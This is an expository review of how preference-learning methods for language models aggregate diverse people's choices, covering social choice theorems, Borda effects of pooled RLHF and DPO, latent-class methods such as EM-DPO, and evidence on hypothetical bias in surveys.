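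The proof begins with the fact that choices depend only on differences in utility, so each type's utility includes a separate constant that the data cannot determine.

Let f be the rule that turns the list of types' utilities for an option into one score. For the ranking not to depend on the unknown constants, adding the same constants to two options' lists must never reverse their order. Suppose also that there are enough options for utilities to take any value within a range. Shirali and colleagues argue that the difference in score between two options can then depend only on the differences between their lists. The effect on the score of two changes made together must therefore equal the sum of their separate effects. If f is also continuous, or never falls when a type's utility rises, it must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Strictly speaking, f could also be an increasing function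 of a weighted sum, such as its cube, but this would rank the options identically.

A weighted sum passes the test because each type's constant adds the same amount to every option's total. Max-min fails because the constants can change which type is worst off. For example, in the Dutch scores that Martinho and colleagues published, each class has its own constant. With these constants included, the worst-off class is at −2.4 under policy 7 and −0.5 under policy 3, so max-min picks policy 3 even with the original weights. Without them, it picks policy 7. If a designer sets every class's utility for the status quo to zero, the worst-off class is at −2.9 under policy 7 and −3.6 under policy 3, so max-min again picks policy 7. The average picks policy 7 in all three cases.

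The Nash product fails for a similar reason. If a class's gains from two options are 1 and 2, its factor in the product is twice as large under the second option. Moving the class's zero point down by 10 turns the gains into 11 and 12, so the factor is only about 9% larger under the second option.

The theorem covers only rules that score an option using the utilities of that option alone. It does not exclude regret, which also uses the utility of each class's best option and so cancels the unknown constant. The Borda count also uses the utilities of other options, so the theorem does not exclude it either. Under both rules, however, the ranking of two options depends on which other options are available.

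Shirali and colleagues also assume that the formula linking utilities to choices is known and the same for every type. This fixes the scale of the utilities but leaves their zero point unknown. If each class can also have its own unknown scale, the average loses its advantage, as the calculation with the want-it-all class shows. The theorem is therefore a good reason to prefer a weighted sum to max-min when classes differ in zero point, but it does not show that utilities from a survey can be added.

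It also does not determine the weights, because a rule that gives all the weight to one type is still a weighted sum. Shirali and colleagues treat equal weight for every person as the natural choice, but accept that a policy-maker might give disadvantaged people more.

### The rule hidden in pooled comparisons

Training one reward model on everybody's comparisons implicitly applies an aggregation rule. If there are unlimited comparisons and the model can give each response any score, its scores rank responses by their Borda count. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern and colleagues trace versions of this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

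Training adjusts the scores the model gives to responses. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each response against random alternatives equals the actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so responses that win more often get higher scores. Shirali and colleagues prove the same result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model.

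If all annotators have the same utilities, ranking by win rate and ranking by utility give the same order. With several types they can differ. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a language model can write a short, medium or long summary, and three equally common types of reader have these utilities:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
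| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short or long summaries do best on average. But types A and C prefer medium to short, and types B and C prefer medium to long. The medium summary wins against both, so training on pooled comparisons ranks it first.

With logit choices, the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative, which is nearly a tie. With the same utilities, it would win 67% if people always chose the summary they liked better. How consistently people choose therefore affects the Borda result here too, because pooled training counts noisy picks instead of complete rankings.

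Shirali and colleagues call this effect the promotion of mediocrity, which is fair if the average is the right standard. But max-min and the Nash product would also choose the medium summary, because it is the only one that gives every type something. The example shows that pooled training does not maximize average utility, but it does not show that the answer is bad.

A second example uses a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 Americans on how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four answers ran from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). Shirali and colleagues divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and others (7%), and estimated each group's utility for each answer. The Borda count puts C first, although every group ranks it only second or third. The average puts D first, which Republicans rank first and the smallest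 group ranks second.

The Borda result also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. Shifting 20% of the probability from some answers to others is enough to change the winner. Among 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, changing these frequencies can alter the Borda ranking for 306 and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, a shift of less than 23% is enough. Collecting more data does not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons.

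The electric-vehicle example is a better illustration of the mathematics than of a public decision. Respondents described their own plans and did not compare outcomes for the country, and the pairwise comparisons are simulated from their answers. Still, no such change could alter the ranking for 80% of the questions, which suggests that the problem is common but far from universal.

For language models, the frequencies depend partly on chance, because a model may produce ten paraphrases of one answer and only one version of another. Halpern and colleagues explain that these near-copies can change the rewards of unrelated responses, and describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones. Developers who use it have to decide when two responses count as similar.

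Actual reward models cannot score each response independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model which adds up fixed features of a response can rank a response that every annotator prefers below the alternative. Because the model must fit all comparisons at once using the same features, more influential comparisons can outweigh a unanimous one. If developers keep only the majority's label for each pair, training instead ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule.

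The Borda result describes the order of the scores, but how often the finished system gives each response depends on how strongly the developers optimize it. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a system that keeps some randomness in its answers. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that the system is asked the same questions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, they prove that pooled training has the same expected effect on each person's utility as letting a randomly drawn annotator answer each question. This is why the language model that advised the bus operator could match residents' choices under a strong penalty. As developers weaken the penalty, the system comes to give mostly the response with the highest Borda score.

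### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this sort. When at least two people rank at least three options, in any order they like, no rule can always produce a consistent social ranking while meeting three conditions: society must prefer a to b if everyone does, its ranking of a and b must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's preferences may always prevail. An and Du place the theorem among several results showing that desirable properties of collective decisions can conflict.

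Majority voting fails because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Borda count fails the second condition. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people, one with utilities of 6 and 1 for two responses and the other with 3 and 9. The second response has the higher average utility and narrowly wins the direct comparison. Adding a third response, with a utility of 2 for both types, raises the first response's Borda score to 0.62 and the second's to 0.55, so their order reverses although nobody has changed their mind about either.

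Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If the rule can also use utilities to compare how much each person gains or loses, the average meets all three conditions in a suitable form. But if each person's utilities have an arbitrary scale and zero point, they don't show whose gain is larger, and the impossibility returns. Estimates from a choice experiment therefore avoid Arrow's impossibility result only to the extent that the designer is willing to compare utility across classes.

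### How much welfare can the data hide?

Even with a common scale, pooled comparisons may not reveal which option has the higher average utility. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people prefer response b to response a by 0.5, while the other 10% find b offensive and prefer a by 10.5. Response b wins 56% of comparisons, but its average utility is 0.6 lower than a's. If everyone instead preferred b by 0.24, b would still win 56% of comparisons, but its average utility would be 0.24 higher than a's. A developer who sees only the 56% win rate cannot tell these populations apart.

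Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem is general, because no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility without information about who gave which answers. One of their proofs adds people who are indifferent to everything. If half of the population is indifferent and the other half has its utilities doubled, average utility stays the same. Increasing the indifferent share and the multiple together keeps the averages fixed but brings every win rate closer to 50%, so in the limit the data look like coin flips whatever the true ranking is.

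A method may still do reasonably well without always finding the best option. The measure of how badly it can fail is called *distortion*:

distortion = largest possible value of (best attainable average utility / average utility achieved)

The maximum covers every set of utilities consistent with the comparisons, with each person's utilities between 0 and 1. Gölz and colleagues proved bounds on distortion for logit choices, which Halpern and colleagues report. The bounds depend on η (eta), the scale factor in the logit formula, which is larger when people choose more consistently.

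Suppose each annotator makes one comparison. As η becomes large, the results are:

- Every possible method has a distortion of at least about η / 2 in some case.
- A reward model trained on pooled comparisons, with no penalty to hold the system back, has a worst-case distortion of at least about η and at most some multiple of η².
- A method called Nash learning from human feedback has a distortion of at most about η / 2, so no method has a better guarantee.

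If η is 20, even the best method could in the worst case achieve only about a tenth of the attainable average utility, and a reward model could do half as well as that or worse. These worst-case guarantees do not predict typical performance. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because when people nearly always pick what they prefer, their choices show which option they prefer but almost nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

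Without a penalty, Nash learning from human feedback looks for a *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities for the responses that no other set beats in more than half of comparisons. Despite its name, it does not maximize the Nash product. If one response beats every other by majority, that response gets a probability of 1. In the circle of A, B and C, each gets one third. Picking one annotator at random and following that person's preferences is also a lottery, but a riskier one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its distortion has no upper limit, because it usually favors a large majority with a weak preference over a small minority with a very strong one.

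Linking each person's answers helps, just as it helps a latent class model find its classes. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types and how common they are, if utilities have a suitable structure. Choice experiments already collect several answers from each person, so their data are better suited than anonymous comparisons to rules other than the Borda count. The scale and the zero point still have to come from the model's assumptions.

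### The case against the average

In the example with the offensive response, averaging protects a minority that a majority vote would not, but it can also sacrifice a minority. Suppose a change gives 90% of people a gain of 1 each and the other 10% a loss of L each. The change raises the average whenever L is below 9, so averaging favors it even at L = 8, when each member of the minority loses eight times what each member of the majority gains.

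Surveys are also poor at measuring such large losses. In a logit model, someone who would lose 8 accepts the change about once in 3,000 choices, and someone who would lose 10 accepts it about once in 22,000. Under averaging, the first change is approved and the second is rejected, but an ordinary survey couldn't distinguish the two people because both would almost always refuse.

Defenders of max-min and regret can therefore reply to Shirali and colleagues that the average also depends on something unknown, and that its mistakes may harm the people with the most to lose. They can also deny that choice data alone should determine the ranking. Max-min needs a zero point, but people may have good moral reasons for choosing one, such as the status quo or a minimum standard of health care. Algorithms that train language models to serve the worst-off group, or to minimize the largest regret, make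 such choices in practice.

Wojtowicz and colleagues combine the two approaches by maximizing average utility while keeping everyone's utility at or above a floor. They measure utility as the gain over choosing between the two options at random, which removes the unknown constant. If the floor is set at the highest level that everyone can reach at once, the result is max-min, with the average used to break ties.

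The solution is also a weighted sum. Each person keeps their ordinary weight, and people who would otherwise fall below the floor get just enough extra weight to reach it. Max-min and the average are therefore more alike than they look, but the extra weights depend on who would lose from the particular set of decisions the system faces.

The researchers calculated the effects using preferences estimated for 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. A system that maximized the average left some of them worse off than random choices would have. Adding a floor removed these harms, and a stricter floor lowered the average further. Most of that decrease came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences. Whether those people deserve the protection is a moral question, and partly a statistical one, because careless answers can also make someone's preferences look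 unusual.

Applying the floor still requires comparing utilities between people, so the problem of scale remains. A designer can avoid this problem by stating the floor in physical units. In the Dutch case, a limit of ten extra minutes on anyone's daily commute would rule out policy 7, and a ban on any increase in traffic deaths would rule out policy 3.

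## Training language models on people of unknown type

Most of these rules require knowing each group's utilities. But developers who collect comparisons of chatbot responses rarely know which group an annotator belongs to, or even what the groups are. Researchers have therefore adapted latent class models to language model training, replacing each class's short list of utility weights with a reward model or an entire language model. These methods can work only if the comparisons contain enough information to separate the groups.

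### What one comparison per person can hide

Suppose half of all annotators have utility weights b and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, −b. If response A is better than response B by d for the first half, it is worse by d for the second half. The logit formula then gives

P(A over B) = ½ × 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) + ½ × 1 / (1 + exp(d)) = ½

for every pair of responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this example to prove that one two-way comparison per person cannot reveal the groups, however many people answer. Two fiercely opposed camps produce the same data as a population that is indifferent to everything.

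Uneven splits cause a similar problem, because two people with opposite weights always have the same combined effect on the totals as two indifferent people. If 60% of annotators have weights b and 40% have −b, the totals for every comparison are the same as if 20% had weights b and 80% were indifferent. But following weights b goes against the preferences of 40% of people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

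Asking annotators to choose among three responses instead of two can reveal groups with opposing preferences. Suppose a response can be casual, neutral or formal, and each step towards formality adds 2 to utility for half of the annotators and subtracts 2 for the rest. Every two-way comparison splits 50-50. When annotators pick one of all three, they choose the response they like most, either formal or casual, 87% of the time and the neutral one 12% of the time, compared with 33% for each response if everyone were indifferent. A single group that disliked neutral responses could also produce these three-way results, but it would choose formal over neutral 79% of the time in a two-way comparison, instead of 50%.

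The general result comes from a 2012 paper by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, one choice per person from an unlimited number of people determines the whole distribution of utility weights under these conditions:

- People choose according to a logit model in which utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response.
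- Each choice is among at least three options.
- The options' features vary enough to take every combination of values in some region around zero.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the options they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments (the averages of the weights' powers) to determine it. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

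These conditions are hard to meet for language models. Reward models learn their own features from text, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends beyond weighted sums of known features. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how many people a developer would need to ask.

Three-way choices, which the paper's subtitle calls a necessity, are necessary only when each person answers once. In the example above, if each annotator compared a formal response with a neutral one twice, 79% would choose the same style both times, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that enough varied comparisons from one person determine that person's weights, but note that the number required grows with the number of features. That is a serious obstacle to estimating every individual's weights. Finding a few groups can take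 far fewer answers per person, because people in the same group have the same weights.

### One copy of the model for each group

Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which applies expectation-maximization to direct preference optimization (DPO), with one copy of the language model for each assumed group. Sorting the annotators into rough clusters gives the copies different starting points. As in ordinary DPO, each copy's probabilities imply a reward for every response. The algorithm uses these rewards in place of utilities to compute membership probabilities. It then retrains every copy with DPO on everyone's choices, weighting each choice by the annotator's membership probability for that copy. The method accepts choices among two or more options, and the experiments used five rounds.

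This produces a separate model for each group. When a system cannot tell which group a user belongs to, the developer needs a single model, and Chidambaram and colleagues look for the one that minimizes the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the average reward of responses from its own model minus that of responses from the single model, using the rewards implied by the group's own model. Training starts with equal weight on every group. After each round, the algorithm recalculates the regrets and gradually shifts weight toward the groups with larger ones. With the published settings, a regret of 3 raises a group's weight by about 3% per round relative to a group with no regret, and training runs for 20 rounds.

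These regrets still depend on scale, so a group that answers more consistently than another gets more protection.

### How well EM-DPO worked

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B, a small language model, with two sets of simulated annotators. The first set was based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of 1,500 simulated people answered 32 questions by drawing answers at random from their country's poll results, and the researchers paired each answer with a rejected answer chosen at random. The second set was based on 990 phrases from a personality questionnaire. The researchers invented three personalities, including two exact opposites that each made up 30% of the population, and had each simulated person choose once between two or three phrases.

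The opposite personalities reproduce the b and −b problem. The table shows the percentage of each personality's test choices that each method predicted correctly. For methods with several models, it uses the best model for each personality. The last column weights the personalities by their population shares.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
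| DPO with known groups | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 | 58.0 |
| Clustering by text, three-way choices | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 57.3 |
| Clustering by text, two-way choices | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 56.1 |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 | 58.0 |

With two-way choices, EM-DPO did no better on average than a single ordinary DPO model, as expected from the theorem. Three-way choices raised its accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the gap between the ordinary model and the models trained with known groups (which also had more data).

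Even that gain is uncertain. The published settings specify 256 evaluation examples, which would give each group's accuracy a standard error of about three percentage points. The ordinary model scored above 50% for both opposite personalities, which must be partly luck, since a response that suits one should put off the other. Picking the best of several models for each personality also favours methods that train more than one. A choice among three phrases contains more information than a choice between two, so three-way feedback might help a little even if the groups were easy to find. The results are consistent with the theory but are weak evidence that the method would be useful in practice.

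In the poll experiment, accuracy weighted by country was 74.2% for EM-DPO, 73.9% for a single DPO model and 74.7% for models trained with known nationalities. Knowing everyone's country added less than one point, so a method that finds groups had little room to improve accuracy. EM-DPO did produce larger gaps in reward between chosen and rejected answers than either alternative. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest this is because EM-DPO found structure within countries, but repeated retraining could also make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

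The step that minimizes regret had clearer results. In the poll experiment, the single model's worst regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the group models at random. In the personality experiment, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. But the researchers calculated these regrets from rewards that EM-DPO estimated, not from the utilities they had planted, so the regrets would be wrong if EM-DPO misidentified the groups.

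### Other ways to train on a mixture

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which preceded this version of EM-DPO, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues train separate reward models. They assign each person entirely to the model that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on the people assigned to it, and repeat. They then train one language model by max-min, finding the group with the lowest expected reward at each step and updating the language model to raise that reward. They prove that a single reward model must leave some groups worse off than a model built for them would, and that their lower limit on this loss rises as a group becomes more distinctive or smaller.

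GPT-4 simulated the annotators in the main experiments. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is worse than chance. The mixture method sorted all the simulated people correctly by its fourth round.

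The gains from max-min training are less certain. Chakraborty and colleagues compared it with single reward models trained on several mixtures of users, but the groups in their method came from an even split, so the fairest comparison is with a single reward model trained on an even split. Across six simulated groups, max-min training produced win rates against the original language model that were 0.8 to 8 percentage points higher than training with that single reward model did. The test used only 50 prompts, which implies a standard error of about seven points for each win rate, and GPT-4 was also the judge.

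Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, calculate membership for each comparison instead of each person. This allows them to use anonymous data, but it discards the link between one person's answers, which latent class models mainly rely on. They trained GPT-2, a very small language model, on film reviews with comparisons in three planted styles, which rewarded positive sentiment, information or grammar. The three parts of the model began with equal weights of one third, and their average membership weights for the matching styles ended near 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. These weights barely changed, although Bohne and colleagues describe the result as clear separation.

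The mixture still scored higher than ordinary DPO on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216), though lower on information (0.326 against 0.363). A version with the mixture weights fixed at one third did nearly as well on sentiment and grammar, so learning how common each style was contributed little to the gains. In a second experiment, the weights depended on the prompt, and scores for positive sentiment rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for film reviews and from 0.648 to 0.734 for book reviews. The groups in this experiment were two kinds of request, which a system can often recognise from the text, so the result provides little evidence about people who disagree over the same request.

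Robotics offers a practical reason to train a few models instead of one per person. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered exoskeletons, which the United States regulates as medical devices. Validating a separate control system for every user would be a heavy burden for a manufacturer, while one system for everybody might suit some users badly. Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore train two, three or five representative reward models.

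Their method first learns to represent movement by predicting how a robot's state will change, without human labels. It then sorts users into groups and fits a reward model to each group. Each model also gives a small weight to labels from users outside its group, which keeps it from overfitting when the group is temporarily very small.

The tests used 30 scripted users and four simulated walking robots. Each user labelled 50 or 100 short movements as good or bad, according to a personal weighting of three features such as stability and speed. With five groups, the method scored 0.54 out of a maximum of 1 for how well separated the groups were, and the best alternative scored 0.27. Three or five reward models generally gave higher utility, both on average and for the worst-off 30% of users, than one shared model or 30 individual ones. These advantages largely persisted when the researchers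 corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

Individual models did worse because each had too few labels to learn from, so pooling labels from similar users can help even when the developer wants to serve individuals. However, the scripted users all used the same threshold for calling a movement good. Real people's thresholds may differ, and a method that ignored this could mistake a stricter rater for one with different preferences. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

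### Finding the average without finding the groups

A developer who has chosen to aggregate preferences by averaging does not need to identify groups. Anonymous choices alone cannot reliably reveal average utility, but response times might supply the missing information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) models a person as gathering noisy evidence about two options until the evidence reaches a threshold for one of them. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in utility, so strong preferences tend to produce quick decisions. Without the response times, the model reduces to the ordinary logit.

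Their estimate of the average difference in utility between A and B is

(1/n) × Σ z × w(t), summed over n people

where z is +1 for choosing A and −1 for choosing B, t is the response time, and w is a function that gives quick answers a large weight and very slow ones almost none. They prove that this estimate is correct on average for any mix of preferences, provided that everyone has the same known threshold. When the threshold is unknown, they estimate it from the distribution of response times, and the result still approaches the truth as the sample grows. One choice per person is enough.

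The previous section gave the example of a response that 90% of people mildly prefer and 10% find offensive. Under this model, the offended minority would decide about five times as fast as the majority. Their speed would show how strongly they object, which can't be inferred from the choices alone.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared the estimated trade-off between money and delay with the average of estimates made separately for each person. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, the method reached 0.998 with 5,000 choices. This was a small improvement over a logit without response times, which levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994.

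Assuming a common threshold raises the problem of scale in another form. If one group is more cautious than another, its members answer more slowly and the method can underestimate how much they care. People comparing chatbot responses also have to read them, which may take much longer than deciding. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but their real data contain no language model responses, and standard preference data sets do not record response times.

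Shirali and colleagues show what developers could do with more information about annotators. If they have pairs of answers from the same person, they can estimate how much utility differences vary across the population and correct DPO approximately. If a member of every type labels each pair of responses, there is an exact method: keep only the pairs on which all types agree. The odds that everyone chooses A rather than B, given that they agree, are

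exp(d₁) × exp(d₂) × … = exp(d₁ + d₂ + …)

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the types' utility differences. The unanimous choices therefore reveal the sum of these differences, and so the average.

In a test with Llama-3-8B and three planted types, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, reward models trained this way agreed with the true average ranking 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. However, developers must discard every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss function of the same general kind can use those pairs and still guarantee finding the best model with enough data.

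### Tests on identified people

Most of these experiments used groups that the researchers had planted. Such tests can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but planted groups usually have sharp boundaries and preferences that the model can represent exactly. Finding groups that the researchers did not plant is a harder test and gives better evidence that real groups exist.

Two large data sets of human feedback record which person gave each answer. PRISM contains feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants in five countries. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM participants rated responses from 1 to 100, while those in Community Alignment chose the best of four. Community Alignment therefore has more than the three options the theorem requires, and it also has many answers from the same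 people.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) used both data sets to test whether personal preferences improve predictions. Their reward model combines a set of weights shared by everyone with an adjustment for each person. If the adjustments capture real differences, removing them should make predictions worse.

Individual adjustments made almost no difference to predictive accuracy. Among 200 English-speaking participants in Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 comparisons each, the shared weights predicted choices about three percentage points better than an existing reward model. Removing the individual adjustments changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Even people with the most data did not benefit from them, and for new participants, adjustments based on five comparisons lowered accuracy by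 1.2 points. The adjustments also gave no reliable gain for 1,029 people in PRISM, who had far fewer comparisons each.

The method can find differences in preferences when they are strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues planted two groups with opposite preferences in PRISM's real responses, and accuracy rose from about 54% without the planted signal to 83% with it. These groups match the b and −b population described earlier, and two-way comparisons were enough to detect them because each person had given several.

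The same study shows how a formatting error can make personalization appear to work. In the published code for LoRe, an earlier method, preferred responses were plain text, while rejected ones still had the brackets and quotation marks of a programming list. A model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model that LoRe was supposed to improve on.

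A good score on a personalization test can also reflect preferences that most people share. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models with no information about the user chose the response that suited that user 70% to 75% of the time, because personal preferences overlap with general ones such as clear structure. A method for finding groups should therefore have to beat a good shared model, not just chance.

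The results from PRISM and Community Alignment do not rule out real groups. Eldagla and colleagues represented the responses with a single 8-billion-parameter model, and those representations may not have captured the features on which people differ. They also estimated an adjustment for each person instead of one for each of a few classes. The robot simulations suggest that estimating by class can work when there is too little data on each person.

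Estimating classes from these data would still be difficult, because EM-DPO assumes that every type of person is equally likely to see a given prompt, and participants usually wrote their own. If people with different political views ask about different subjects, for example, the algorithm could mistake a difference in subject for a difference in preference. The options people see in PRISM also depend on their earlier choices, because the model that wins the first turn of a conversation supplies all the responses in later turns.

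## Do people choose in reality as they say in surveys?

No method of finding or combining groups can correct survey answers that people wouldn't act on. Someone can say in a survey that they would pay €300 a year for safer roads without having to pay it. Researchers measure the resulting hypothetical bias by comparing people's answers to a hypothetical choice with their answers to the same choice when real money or goods are at stake.

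### The size of the difference

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen et al., 2005) covers 28 studies that measured hypothetical and actual payments in the same way. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 1.35. The mean was higher, at 2.60, because the ten largest ratios averaged 10.3, while the other 73 averaged 1.54. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern that explained the largest ratios.

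The bias also grew with the stated amount. Their model predicts almost no overstatement when people say they would pay $10, and a ratio of 2 when they say $32.50. Some of this pattern may be an artefact, because an answer that is too high by chance raises both the stated amount and the ratio.

Other meta-analyses give different averages. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two on average. Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* found an average factor of only about 1.2 across 77 studies. Researchers also disagree about whether choice experiments produce less bias than asking people directly what they would pay. Penn and Hu's *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018) found less bias in choice experiments across 131 studies, and Murphy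 and colleagues had found the same for choice-based questions in general. Schmidt and Bijmolt, however, found more overstatement with indirect methods of this kind than with direct questions.

Most of those studies used direct questions. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, a review in two parts, looked only at choice experiments and found 57 that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. Slightly more than half showed clear bias, but the fields differed greatly:

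| Field | Studies | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | Little or no bias in 7 |
| Environment | 15 | Mixed |
| Consumer goods | 18 | Strong evidence of bias in 11 |
| Transport | 14 | No significant bias in only 2 |

Haghani and colleagues suggest that people take questions about their health more seriously than questions about pasta. The design of the health studies may also have helped, since all ten compared two sets of choices by the same people, who may have tried to appear consistent.

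In transport the bias usually runs the other way, and people pay more to save time than they say they would. Drivers in a San Diego road-pricing project valued their time much more highly when they paid tolls than survey answers implied. In a laboratory experiment where participants either imagined an unexpected wait or sat through it, the value they placed on avoiding the imagined wait was 70% of the value they placed on avoiding the real one.

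One explanation is that people in a calm state underestimate how much they will dislike something unpleasant. Participants in another experiment likewise paid more to avoid eating an unpleasant food when they would really have to eat it. If this explanation is right, surveys may understate how much people dislike delays and other irritations that an AI system could impose. The explanation also rules out applying one correction to every survey answer, because halving every stated amount would make the error worse for travel time.

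### Money, trade-offs and consistency

The effect of a bias on an AI system depends on which part of the objective the bias changes. When people overstate what they would pay for everything, the estimated weight on money is too small. A system that uses this weight will spend too much, but it will still rank equally expensive options correctly.

Survey respondents often overstate their willingness to buy something at all, but not how much extra they would pay for particular features. In one study that Haghani and colleagues describe, participants choosing steaks said they would buy too often when the purchase was hypothetical, but the extra amounts they would pay for particular features showed no significant bias. In another, people agreed to donate towards restoring burnt land three times as often when no money changed hands. Many of the studies in the review found bias in total willingness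 to pay but not in the trade-offs between attributes. Survey answers are therefore a better guide to how to design a programme than to whether the public wants to pay for it.

The trade-offs people make can also change when their choices are real. In an experiment on food additives, information about health risks affected hypothetical choices more, while information about taste affected choices more when participants had to buy and eat the food. A system that planned menus from the hypothetical answers would give too much weight to avoiding additives and serve food that people enjoyed less.

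Finally, people may choose more or less consistently in a survey than in life, which changes the scale of the weights. Studies in all the fields have found such differences. Survey answers usually contain less noise, because respondents see only the listed attributes, while real choices also depend on things researchers did not record. A change of scale can alter how a weighted average ranks the options if it affects only one class, but not if it affects everyone equally.

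The invented city with self-driving buses shows how a bias in one class can matter. Suppose a dollar of fare has a weight of −1 for everyone. As before, 60% of residents give safety a weight of 3 and speed a weight of 1, and the other 40% reverse these weights. The minority's survey answers match its real choices in every row of the table, and only the majority's answers vary. The last column compares two buses with the same fare, one a unit safer and the other a unit faster.

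| Majority's survey weights | Average weights: safety, speed, dollar | Price the system would pay per unit of safety | Per unit of speed | Bus chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.2, 1.8, −1.0 | $2.20 | $1.80 | Safer |
| Dollar weight halved | 2.2, 1.8, −0.7 | $3.14 | $2.57 | Safer |
| Safety weight 2 instead of 3 | 1.6, 1.8, −1.0 | $1.60 | $1.80 | Faster |
| All weights halved | 1.3, 1.5, −0.7 | $1.86 | $2.14 | Faster |

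When the majority understates how much it minds paying, the system also overspends on speed, which matters mainly to the minority. When the majority merely answers less consistently, the system buys the wrong bus, although nobody's trade-offs have changed. A majority vote by class would choose the safer bus in all four cases, because each class still prefers the same bus. An average is more exposed to hypothetical bias than a majority vote because it uses the sizes of the weights.

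### Moral choices

Payment is a poor test for questions about whom a system should harm. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn et al. (2018) instead gave students a dilemma that appeared real. The students first answered ten hypothetical questions about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came one at a time to a laboratory with a cage of five mice, a cage with one mouse, and an electric shock machine. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The students did not know that the machine would never deliver a shock.

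The students' answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button. A separate group of 83 students read a description of the mouse experiment and said what they would do. They were twice as likely to spare the single mouse as the students who faced real cages. However, the British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour* reports that students who had favoured sacrificing one to save several in the dilemmas pressed the button faster, if they pressed it, and felt less doubt and discomfort.

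The mouse experiment is weaker evidence against surveys than it may seem. The students who faced the real mice had answered questions about human deaths but not the hypothetical question about mice, so the experiment does not show whether their answers to that question would have predicted their choices. A single button press is also a noisy measure of a person's moral views. *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019) reported the opposite result from a real dilemma about children losing meals.

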